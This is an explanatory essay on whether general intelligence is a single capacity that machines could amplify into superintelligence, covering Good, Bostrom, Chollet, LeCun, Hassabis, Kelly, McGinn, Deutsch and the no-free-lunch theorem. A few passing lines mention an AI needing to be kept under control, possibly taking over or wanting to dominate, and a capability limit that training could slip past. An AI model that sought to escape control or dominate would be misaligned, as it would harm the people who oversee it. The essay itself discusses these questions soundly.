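# Is general intelligence one capacity that can be amplified? Human cognitive limits and the idea of superintelligence

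## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking. The most common argument that a machine could become superintelligent starts from the claim that people have general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and solve many different kinds of problems. A machine could have more of this same ability, the argument goes, and would then outdo people at all mental work. That includes designing machines, so it would design better machines than people can.

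That argument contains three separate claims. One is that general intelligence is a single ability. If it is, "more of it" has a definite meaning, and a gain improves performance on every kind of intellectual task at once. If it is a bundle of abilities that merely tend to go together in people, a machine could improve greatly in some and barely in others, and anyone who called it smarter than a human would have to specify in which abilities.

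Another claim is that the ability can be increased, for example by faster hardware, more memory or more training. This could be false even if the ability is one thing. Height is a single quantity, but adults cannot increase theirs.

The remaining claim is that performance can exceed human limits, and whether it can depends on the task. In noughts and crosses, any careful adult can force a draw, so no intellect could beat such a player. In chess, computers passed the best humans decades ago, so the game allows better play than humans had achieved.

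### Where the idea and the doubt come from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

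This passage is persuasive largely because Good defines the machine as surpassing people at all intellectual activities, which include designing machines. The definition leaves open whether engineers could build a machine that surpassed people in every activity at once. It also leaves open whether each better machine could make the next improvement as easily as the last, which is the question that models of self-improvement address.

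The doubt that general intelligence is one capacity that can be amplified is older than AI. In 1859, Darwin expected that psychologists would explain each mental power as a gradual acquisition. Evolutionary psychologists, whose field took shape in the 1960s and 1970s, concluded that much of the human mind consists of special-purpose adaptations to problems our ancestors faced. On that view, the human mind is one specialised design among many possible ones, and it is unclear what having more of it would mean. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, held a similar view. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described the mind as a large collection of separate, simple programs.

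The rival view is that the mind is a general learner that experience can turn to almost any purpose. John Locke's blank slate is the famous version, and in 1950 Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook with little mechanism and many blank sheets. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, traces the history of both views and considers both probably wrong. He argues that people acquire most of their skills during their lives, but start with inborn assumptions about objects, agents, numbers and space that determine which skills come easily.

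### General intelligence, AGI and superintelligence

General intelligence, as defined above, is an ability, and the definition does not specify whether that ability depends on one capacity or many. General intelligence differs from *g*, the statistical factor that summarises the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, loosely means a machine with general intelligence of about human breadth, but researchers disagree about anything more exact. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the published definitions by whether the system must be able to do the tasks straight away or be able to learn them, and by which tasks count (anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do). OpenAI's charter describes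 systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so its definition is about being able to do important tasks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken of a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can.

These wordings can lead to different conclusions about the same case. A company that built ten thousand narrow programs, one for each occupation, might satisfy OpenAI's charter because the charter uses the plural "systems", but few people would say that the company had built a general intelligence.

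The definition of superintelligence is similarly loose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". An earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), set a similar standard: the intellect had to be far cleverer than even the most gifted people in nearly all fields, and Bostrom counted creativity in science, wisdom and social ability among these. Bostrom left open what a superintelligence would be made of, and allowed for a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue.

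Both definitions concern performance. A system could meet either one with a single very powerful ability or with many separate ones, so evidence that intelligence consists of many separate abilities would not show that superintelligence is impossible. It would, however, weaken the inference from "this machine is getting smarter" to "it will soon be better at everything". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related complaint. Its main objection to Bostrom's 2014 book is that the book devotes no substantial space to what intelligence is and uses three quite different conceptions of it.

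Bostrom distinguishes three forms that a superintelligence could take.

Speed superintelligence is a human-like mind that runs faster. The simplest example is an emulation of a human brain on fast hardware. A mind running 1,000 times faster than ours would experience a century in about 37 days. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) repeats Bostrom's example of a mind at 10,000 times human speed that writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that rate amount to about four and a half years of thinking. Such a mind would also have to wait for physical events. Bostrom imagines it watching a friend's dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for several hours, though a fall from table height would seem to last only a little over one hour.

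Collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing thinker or organisation across many very general domains. An example would be a million copies of one good chemist, each testing a different compound and all sharing their results. In 1998 Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community as superintelligences, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. They also fall short of the later definition given here, because a collective superintelligence has to outperform every existing cognitive system, including them.

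Quality superintelligence is a mind at least as fast as ours that thinks much better. The usual comparison is with animals. According to a 1998 *FAQ* on superintelligence and related ideas, speeding up a dog's brain, however much, does not produce the equivalent of a human one. By analogy, there could be thoughts that no human brain would reach at any speed. However, a person with enough paper and patience can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, including, in principle, that of a quality superintelligence. Bostrom's claim is therefore about what people can do in practice, since working through a program for a billion years without understanding what it computes does not count as being good at a task.

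The three forms of superintelligence suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who ran ten times faster would find it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would be only a little faster than one. Bostrom nonetheless holds that the three forms have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually build the others. That may be true of a sped-up human mind, which can at least study how minds work, but it is not true of a sped-up dog mind. The equivalence therefore depends on starting with a mind that can already design better ones, and that assumption needs a separate argument.

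Others doubt that speed belongs on the list. In a lecture at Gresham College, Wilks (2019) said that engineers can always get more raw speed with enough parallel hardware, and that he found it hard to connect speed itself with any advance in a program's intelligence.

### Having a skill and being able to acquire one

Playing chess well is a skill. Someone who has never seen a chessboard and plays decently after a month of practice has shown an ability to acquire skills. In people the two go together, because a strong player must have learned chess and could probably have learned many other things.

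Chollet points out that this inference fails for machines. In the 1970s many researchers thought a program would need general planning and reasoning abilities to win at chess. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through possible moves, and neither the program nor the know-how behind it carried over to anything except similar board games.

Developers can, in Chollet's phrase, "buy" skill for a program by writing their own knowledge into it or by giving it practically unlimited practice. OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players of the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100, and within days of the public gaining access to it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

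Chollet turns the distinction into a formal definition. An "intelligent system" gains experience of a task and produces a "skill program", a frozen routine that then handles new situations in that task on its own. A finished chess engine is a skill program; the training method that produced it is the intelligent system. Chollet measures the intelligence of the system by how efficiently it produces good skill programs over some range of tasks, and corrects for three things:

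- what the system knew beforehand (its priors);
- how much practice it had (its experience);
- how far the test situations differ from what it practised on (generalisation difficulty).

If two beginners know equally little about a game and play the same hundred practice matches, the one who plays better afterwards has shown more intelligence. This idea has a long history in psychology, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) cites H. Woodrow's definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity".

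Chollet used this definition to build the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard to solve from memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, warns that a test of this kind may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. Definitions based on performance, by contrast, may be so loose that existing systems easily meet them.

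Much of the disagreement about superintelligence comes down to whether people mean skill at tasks or efficiency at learning new ones. Superhuman skill at a thousand known tasks is good evidence of ability at those tasks, but weaker evidence of ability at a task the machine wasn't trained for. Inventing a better kind of machine is partly such a task. Still, a machine that learns inefficiently can surpass people. OpenAI could give a machine forty-five thousand years of practice, which no person could get. Where practice is plentiful and success is easy to check, inefficient learning may not matter much.

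### How a language model is made

Most of the recent evidence about machines concerns language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a simplified account of how developers make one. They first build a very large computer and use it for pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The standard measure of success is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Researchers take text the model has not seen, note the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Lower is better, and a model that was always certain and right would score zero. After pretraining, developers draw out particular abilities by further training.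 The most important method is reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. For example, the model attempts a coding problem many times, an automatic test checks each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

The distinction between having a skill and acquiring one is less clear in language models. They learn many skills in pretraining, from more text than any person could read. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could also pick up a task from a few examples in its input, with no further training. This is a kind of skill acquisition, but it is hard to say how much of it is new learning and how much is recall of something similar in the training text.

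Whether general intelligence is one ability has become a practical question. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how smart AI may become relative to people. They favoured basing these limits on perplexity, alongside other evaluations, and called it "our closest approximation of model IQ". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within days that large-scale reinforcement learning can make a model considerably more capable without changing its pretraining loss, from which perplexity is calculated, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. If Kaplan is right, a limit on perplexity alone would leave much of what makes models capable unrestricted.

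The evidence on the three claims includes philosophical argument, mathematical theorems, a century of human test scores, and laboratory work on the limits of human thought. For machines, it also includes statistics on benchmark results, experiments that train a model on one thing and test it on another, studies of the effects of extra speed and thinking time, and theoretical models and records of AI systems improving AI.

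## The argument that human intelligence is specialised, and the replies

The argument for superintelligence starts from the claim that people have general intelligence, and some prominent AI researchers deny that claim. Goldfeder and colleagues make the fullest case against it in a February 2026 paper. One of the paper's four authors is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and led AI research at Meta for years.

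### Why human ability might only look general

Goldfeder and colleagues consider two senses in which people call human intelligence general, and argue that both are circular. In the first, an ordinary educated adult can do many unlike things, such as planning a trip, threading a needle and following an abstract argument. In the second, people can train for whatever task they choose, whether medicine, plumbing or advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues object that people list the things that people do, call the list general, and then find that people do well on it. A list based on the abilities of bats would include echolocation, and humans would fail that item.

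They next explain why some abilities feel basic to us. To survive, our ancestors had to walk, grasp objects and recognise what they saw, and evolution made us so good at these things that they seem effortless. Chess did not help them survive, so it seems hard. The order is roughly reversed for computers, and engineers had good chess programs long before they had robots that could walk well. This is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. It suggests that our sense of which tasks are easy depends on our evolutionary history as much as on the tasks.

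Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans are bad at chess. Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest player of all time, so he represents the most that human adaptation has achieved at the game. He is good for a human but not compared with the best computers, and it is no longer especially hard to write a program that plays far above his level.

In the last step, they argue that we feel general because we cannot perceive what we are unable to do. They add that there are so many possible functions that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of them. For example, a rule that turns thirty yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no answer is a table with more than a billion rows, and the number of different tables is 2 raised to the number of rows. Almost all of them have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise it row by row.

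The counting argument proves little about people, because no physical machine could store more than a tiny share of those tables either, and nobody has a use for them. Chess is better evidence, because it has rules and patterns, people care about it, and human skill still levels off far below what is possible. But this is a limit on how well people play, and someone who has never seen a board can learn to play a reasonable game within weeks. Goldfeder and colleagues say that we adapt well "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address", and it is hard to see how that range could include algebra or flying an aeroplane unless it is very wide.

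### What they would put in place of general intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead of AGI. An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They acknowledge that their definition is close to Chollet's, but they reject his choice of human intelligence as the benchmark.

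They expect such systems to be specialists. Organisms face trade-offs, so an animal that does well in one niche often does worse in others. Similarly, when engineers train one model on several tasks, the tasks can compete for the model's capacity, and performance on each may get worse. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, made its large gains by concentrating on that problem. They conclude that tasks as different as predicting protein shapes and folding laundry should be done by separate AI systems.

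They allow that a single system could match the specialists if it recreated specialisation inside itself, for example by sending each input to a suitable subset of its parameters. Some large models already work this way. To a user, such a model is still one system that does many things. The argument for specialisation is therefore mostly about how to build capable machines, and it places little restriction on what one machine could do.

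Goldfeder and colleagues fault OpenAI's definition of AGI because evaluators would have to test a system on an ever-growing set of tasks. Their new term, SAI, also has this weakness, since an evaluator would have to choose which new skills to time and how much each one counts. They restrict the choice to tasks with "utility", but they leave that word undefined and say that the choice of definition barely affects their argument. The definition would affect any measurement, however, since a system could learn new board games quickly and new laboratory techniques slowly.

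### General and universal intelligence

The paper followed a public quarrel. LeCun had objected to the term AGI for some time. In a talk in Paris while he was still at Meta, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called it a misnomer because human intelligence is "quite specialized". In December 2025 he went further on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck*, where he said that general intelligence does not exist and that our feeling of being general is an illusion, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He again used chess as his example, arguing that good play requires searching a large tree of possible moves and that people lack the speed and memory to do it.

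Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined as the ability to do well across all computable environments. Hassabis agreed that nobody has universal intelligence. He accepted the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no learning method is best for every problem, and agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. By a general system he meant one whose architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks the human brain and today's large AI models are both approximately general in this sense. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

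Hassabis also drew the opposite conclusion from the chess example. He wrote that Carlsen may not play perfectly, but it is amazing that humans, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues answered him in their paper two months later. They denied that they had confused the two ideas and said that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They think it is far from obvious that the brain is even approximately a universal computer. Even if it is, they say, people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

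Hassabis and LeCun could both be right, because they are describing different things. Hassabis's definition concerns what an architecture could learn with unlimited resources, and LeCun's objection concerns what people do with the resources they have. Neither idea helps much in deciding whether a machine is generally intelligent. A 1980s home computer could run any program, including a modern language model, given enough memory and time, but nobody would call it intelligent for that reason. Hassabis's definition is therefore too easy to meet, while LeCun's standard is so strict that no physical system could meet it.

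Most people who call humans general mean that people can learn a wide range of useful tasks from a realistic amount of time and instruction. The invention of the 747 is better evidence for generality in this sense than any appeal to idealised computers. Someone on LeCun's side could reply that engineers designed the aeroplane by breaking the work into pieces that evolved skills could manage and leaving much of the arithmetic to machines. That is true, but the ability to break up an unfamiliar problem in this way is itself useful for many kinds of problem.

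The disagreement made little difference to what Hassabis and LeCun expected in the short run. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 Hassabis said existing systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and LeCun also thought that language models were not a path to human-level intelligence. By Google's I/O conference later that year, Hassabis was more optimistic, though his view that brains are general had not changed. The Decoder quotes him as placing humanity in "the foothills of the singularity" and reports that he thought AGI possible within five years.

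### Many dimensions, and whether "smarter than humans" means anything

LeCun's objection is to the word "general". Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objects to the word "smarter" as well. His essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, which he published in 2017 and also posted on his blog, The Technium, makes five claims against the idea that a superhuman AI will soon take over:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions, so it is meaningless to speak of something "smarter than humans".
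2. Human minds are not general-purpose, and AI minds will not be either.
3. Cost will limit how far anyone can reproduce human thinking in another material.
4. No dimension of intelligence is infinite.
5. Intelligence is only one of the things that progress depends on.

Kelly's most important claim is that intelligence is not one quantity, and he defends it with examples from animals. If it were one quantity, zoologists should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla from least to most intelligent, but they have no measure for doing so. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, though people do better at most other things. Kelly compares the idea of a scale of intelligence with the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top, which is wrong because every living species has an equally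 long line of ancestors.

Minds can sometimes be ranked even if intelligence has many dimensions. Suppose we could score minds A and B on each of *n* abilities, weight each ability by how much it matters, and add up the results. If A is ahead on some abilities and behind on others, as with the squirrel and the human, the ranking depends on the weights, and Kelly is right that there is no neutral answer. But if A is at least as good on every ability and better on some, A ranks higher with any set of positive weights, so "smarter" has a clear meaning.

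Kelly himself gives an example of this. He lists about two dozen kinds of mind that might one day exist, and the first is like a human mind but answers faster. It would match us on every other dimension.

Only part of the first claim remains, the prediction that no single entity will outperform humans at everything we do. Kelly compares minds with machinery. After two hundred years of industry, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, yet no single machine beats an average human at every physical task. He adds the engineering rule that nobody can optimise every dimension at once, so a general-purpose device will perform worse than specialised ones.

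The rule that specialists outperform generalists is sound, but a machine would only have to outperform people to count as superintelligent, and it could do that while losing to a specialised program in every field. A system that played chess somewhat worse than the best chess engine would still beat Carlsen. The trade-off between breadth and specialised skill also depends on fixed resources. A brain has to fit in a skull and run on about twenty watts, while a data centre can hold a thousand specialised programs and another program to choose among them. The protein-folding argument of Goldfeder and colleagues also omits the comparison with people, because it compares a generalist AI with a specialist AI and not with a human chemist.

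Kelly's claim that intelligence is finite is also too weak to support his conclusion. He asks why humans could not already be at the maximum, or close to it. In chess, we know that we are not. A dimension of intelligence can have a limit far above the human level, and superintelligence requires only that enough of the abilities that matter have such limits.

Kelly's objection about growth is now dated. In 2017 he could find no evidence that AI was improving exponentially, and the experts he asked told him that no measure of its intelligence existed. Researchers have since built many such measures. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level AI by 2029, told him that exponentially growing effort adds one level of ability at a time. That answer has held up better. Kelly rightly took it as almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion, but steady progress of that kind would also pass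 the human level, with more warning.

Kelly's claims about materials and progress are separate from the question of whether human intelligence is specialised. He argues that two computers that are equivalent in theory may run at enormously different speeds, so a mind made of silicon will probably think in unhuman ways. Such a mind might still think better than ours. He also argues that no amount of thought replaces experiments, since cells grow at their own pace and physicists need a collider to learn what happens to particles. That would limit how quickly a superintelligence could cure cancer, but it has no bearing on whether someone could build one. Kelly ends by granting that he could be wrong about all of this, and he thinks an AI singularity is highly unlikely but not impossible.

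### Problems that may be closed to human minds

Kelly and LeCun describe human limits mostly by citing machines and animals that do better. Some philosophers have argued for a stronger kind of limit, a class of truths that people could never understand. Colin McGinn gave the idea its standard form in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that property or theory. A monkey's mind is presumably closed to the property of being an electron. Electrons still exist, so closure is a fact about the mind and implies nothing mysterious about the world.

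McGinn illustrates this with an imaginary mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. It could never form the concept of an atom, because nobody perceives atoms. It could still notice that solid things resist pressure and wonder why, but it would never find the answer. He thinks human minds must also work according to some principles. He expects that these do not allow us to solve every problem we can pose, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if they did.

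His main example is consciousness. McGinn argues that the brain must have some natural property that explains how it produces experience, but that we cannot discover this property through introspection, which shows us our experiences and not how they depend on the brain. He also argues that a full theory of how brains produce experience would cover the bat's brain, and that someone who understood it would seem to understand what echolocation feels like to a bat. People cannot form a concept of that feeling, so they probably cannot grasp the theory.

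If McGinn is right, a mind could be better than ours in a way that greater speed alone would not achieve. A machine that formed concepts differently might easily understand how the brain relates to the mind. But the philosopher Jerry Fodor concluded more generally that any finite mind has a built-in structure that limits the thoughts it can have. A superintelligence would therefore also be unable to understand some things, and people might be able to understand some of them.

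Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) give the most detailed reply in *The end of science?*. They point out that McGinn conflates having no accurate theory of something with having a theory but no intuitive feel for it. Mathematicians can work out the edges, corners and symmetries of a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, though they probably cannot picture one. Physicists predict quantum experiments with extreme accuracy, yet Richard Feynman said that nobody understands quantum mechanics. McGinn's evidence about consciousness is largely that the problem baffles us. Bafflement is normal even in the parts of physics that we have theories for, so it is weak evidence that we will never have a theory of consciousness.

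Boudry and colleagues also object to considering the human brain in isolation. Human eyes cannot detect ultraviolet light, but people built instruments that can. Similarly, writing extends memory, mathematics extends reasoning, and a scientific community knows things that none of its members knows in full. They suggest that if human understanding has limits, reaching them will feel like wading into a swamp, with each step harder than the last, and there may be no point at which progress stops completely.

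To show how such predictions go wrong, they imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens notice that human brains evolved among medium-sized, slow-moving objects in weak gravity, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time or quantum states. But physicists have worked out both, although human biology has hardly changed since then.

This is a good argument against confident pessimism, but it depends on a biased sample, because the hard problems we know to be solvable are the ones people eventually solved. A problem we could never solve would look today like any other open question, or might not have occurred to us. Boudry and colleagues accept that we may never understand some areas of reality, but they put the burden of proof on McGinn's side, which would have to show that no possible combination of tools and collaborators would help. That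 is nearly impossible to show, so failing to show it is weak evidence either way.

Their appeal to tools faces a further difficulty when the tools are AI systems. A climate scientist who runs a model on a computer still knows what the equations mean. If an AI system devised a theory, checked it and used it to make correct predictions while nobody could follow the reasoning, humanity would in some sense have the theory, but it would be odd to treat this as proof that human minds have no limits.

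### People as universal explainers

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computation, holds that people could understand anything an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can carry out the computations of any other. On his account, the brain is such a computer, so it can think anything that an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory. People can remove those limits by using the same fast hardware that the AGI runs on. He concludes that nobody need fear an AGI that would be to us as we are to insects.

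The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that extraterrestrials might comprehend something beyond quantum mechanics that we could not, as apes cannot comprehend quantum mechanics. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch - AI, America, Fun, & Bayes*, Deutsch replied that any special part of a brain needed for such thoughts would work by sending signals and adjusting chemicals. He argued that an artificial device could compute the same signals, and that a person fitted with it would gain the missing ability.

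The step from computing to understanding is difficult because a person could carry out the steps of a program for a billion years without knowing what it computes. Deutsch accepts that hardware is not enough. He told Patel that an ape could probably have a human intellect if someone rewired its neurons in the right way. If so, apes have universal hardware too, and it cannot be what separates people from them. The difference has to be in the software, and no fact about computers in general shows that human software can explain everything.

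Deutsch bases this on the philosopher Karl Popper's account of knowledge, in which people guess at explanations and criticise the guesses. Deutsch believes that every thinking being must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way. If there is only one way to do it and we have it, no mind could have a better one. This is a bold view of explanation. Human history is consistent with it, but also with the possibility that people are merely very good at explaining the things they happen to be able to explain.

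Patel pressed Deutsch on whether every person is a universal explainer. He cited a survey in which over a fifth of American adults could not do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replied that in so large a group the cause must be software, meaning culture, interests and what people have been willing to learn. For example, a friend of his would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. He counted only brain damage, or running out of memory or speed, as hardware limits. Patel then cited identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores still correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some unidentified trait that leads parents to treat them alike. Because this explanation can appeal to any unmeasured cause, it is hard to refute, and the twin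 data do not support it.

In online debates about this view, sceptics have asked whether a person with an IQ of 70 is a universal explainer and, if not, whether someone at 80 or 90 is. Wherever the threshold lies, people ten points below it must be permanently unable to understand some truths, while people ten points above it can only be faster than those at it. Nobody has proposed a plausible threshold.

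Deutsch counts nearly everyone as universal, except people with brain damage. He then has to explain why so many people fail to understand things despite having years to learn them and good reasons to do so. One could instead say that no one is universal, or that universality is a matter of degree, in which case a machine might have more of it than the cleverest human.

Defenders can answer that a sharp line is compatible with wide variation above it. A pocket calculator with fixed functions cannot run arbitrary programs, while a cheap programmable computer can, though it may be millions of times slower than an expensive one. People might differ as slow and fast computers do. If they differ only in speed and memory, then someone who cannot follow a proof in an hour should be able to follow it given a year, a good teacher and plenty of paper. In practice people often still fail, though it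 is hard to tell whether the cause is inability or boredom, and Deutsch would blame boredom.

The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports Deutsch's answer to a test for AGI that Sam Altman had proposed. Deutsch thinks no test of output could identify a general intelligence, because choosing their own problems and motives is what makes people general. In 2019 he had also written that every gain in AI came from narrowing what programs could consider. That described chess engines well, but developers of language models have since made large gains by training on far more varied material.

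### Room above us, or only more speed

If human minds are a collection of skills that suited our ancestors, there is no reason to think that they are near the best possible at mathematics, engineering or persuasion, which our ancestors practised little or only in small groups. People who argue that human intelligence is specialised do not always draw this conclusion, and LeCun and Kelly instead offer specialisation as a reason for doubt about superintelligence. Carlsen's weakness at chess compared with computers is evidence of how far machines can surpass us. Goldfeder and colleagues' definition of SAI requires a machine that can learn to exceed humans at every human task, and a machine that had done so would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. LeCun does not deny that this is possible. According to The Decoder, he disagrees with people who fear it because he thinks an intelligent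 system need not want to dominate anyone.

Specialisation does weaken the earlier inference that progress in one field will bring progress in all of them. A machine's builders might have to improve it one field at a time.

The opposing view is that human intelligence is universal. If people can already understand anything, human-style intelligence is one capacity in a strong sense and has no higher form, so a superintelligence would be a faster version of us with a better memory. *Are Human Brains Universal?*, a post from an online debate, argues for this by comparing humans with chimpanzees, which could never build aeroplanes and rockets or talk across oceans. The post finds no similar list of useful things that a superintelligence could do and that humans could not manage in the lifetime of the universe. This is weak evidence, because humans may be unable to name what they are missing,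 just as chimpanzees could not have named rockets.

Even a difference only in speed and memory would not be small. Deutsch himself told Patel that people could not solve some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, in the age of the universe. A sped-up mind of the kind Bostrom describes could finish this century a task that would take people ten thousand years. The post compares a computer chip's 5 billion cycles per second with a human rate of at most two. That exaggerates the difference, since a chip does far less in one cycle than a person does in one thought, but the real ratio could still be very large.

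Deutsch answers that people would speed up too. Patel doubted that anyone could expand the brain so easily, and his doubt seems reasonable, because a person with a fast computer still reads its output at human speed. Until someone finds a way to speed up the brain itself, a machine that thinks quickly would keep its advantage over people who use fast computers.

Argument alone can therefore rule out some inferences. Superintelligence could be possible even though intelligence has many dimensions, and people might be unable to keep up with a machine even if their brains are universal computers. But argument cannot determine how far human performance in law, biology or engineering falls below the best possible, or how much a gain in one field would help in the others. Goldfeder and colleagues note that training on several tasks helps a model when the tasks share an underlying structure and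 can harm it when they compete. Researchers have to measure which of these happens for the tasks people care about, and how large the effect is.

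## What theorems say about solving every kind of problem

Hassabis and LeCun disagree about whether people have general intelligence, but Hassabis accepts the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result that LeCun's side relies on. Critics often cite the theorem as proof that general intelligence cannot exist. The theorem is correct, and anyone can prove a small case by counting.

### Eight functions and every way to search them

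Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied searches for the best value of an unknown function. For example, a chemist might have a million possible drug mixtures, each with some recovery rate, and be able to learn a mixture's rate only by testing it. A search method is a rule that uses the results so far to choose the next untested mixture. Wolpert and Macready proved that any two methods do equally well on average over all possible functions, if both test the same number of different points and computing time is ignored. Hill climbing, which moves towards better values, does only as well on average as a method that moves towards worse ones or one that chooses at random.

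In the small case, there are three points, A, B and C, and a function gives each one the value 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions. The aim is to find a 1 in as few tests as possible, without testing any point twice. The table compares two search orders.

| Value at A | Value at B | Value at C | Tests needed in order A, B, C | Tests needed in order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
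| 0 | 0 | 0 | never finds a 1 | never finds a 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both orders find a 1 on the first test for four functions, on the second for two and on the third for one, and both find none for the remaining function. Each order is faster than the other on two functions and slower on two others.

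Every other method gives the same totals. Whichever point a search tests first, four of the eight functions have a 1 there. If the result is 0, four functions remain possible, and whichever point the search tests next, two of them have a 1 there. If that result is also 0, two functions remain, and one has a 1 at the last point. Choosing the second point cleverly does not help, because the result at one point gives no information about the others.

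The full theorem applies the same reasoning to N points that can each take k values. After m tests, exactly k^(N−m) functions fit any given sequence of results, whichever method produced it. In the small case, 2^(3−2) = 2 functions fit the sequence "0, then 1".

This proof counts all eight functions equally, which assumes that they are equally likely. Suppose instead that the values can only rise or stay the same from A to C, as might happen if the points were increasing doses of a drug. Only four functions are left: 000, 001, 011 and 111. A search that starts at C finds a 1 on its first test in three of the four cases, while a search that starts at A does so in one. Starting at C is at least as good as starting at A for all four functions, so it is the better method.

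The theorem also holds under a slightly weaker assumption. Igel and Toussaint found the exact condition, which Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) restate in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*. All methods perform equally well if and only if functions with the same values in a different arrangement are equally likely. In the small case, 001, 010 and 100 must be equally likely, but 000 can have any probability. Knowing that good values are rare therefore doesn't help a search method, which needs some information about where they tend to be.

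Machine learning has its own versions of the theorem. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) describe two in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. In one, a program studies examples that each carry one of two labels, then predicts the labels of new examples. Averaged over every possible way of labelling the examples, every learning program is right 50% of the time. In the other, which involves no averaging, every learning program does badly on some problem that another program solves perfectly. This is true however the world is arranged, but people may never encounter such a problem.

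### The theorem as an argument against general intelligence

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that we "know this for a fact" from the no-free-lunch theorem. He described the theorem as stating that no problem-solving algorithm can outperform chance across all possible problems. He concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem, and that human intelligence is specialised in being human just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus.

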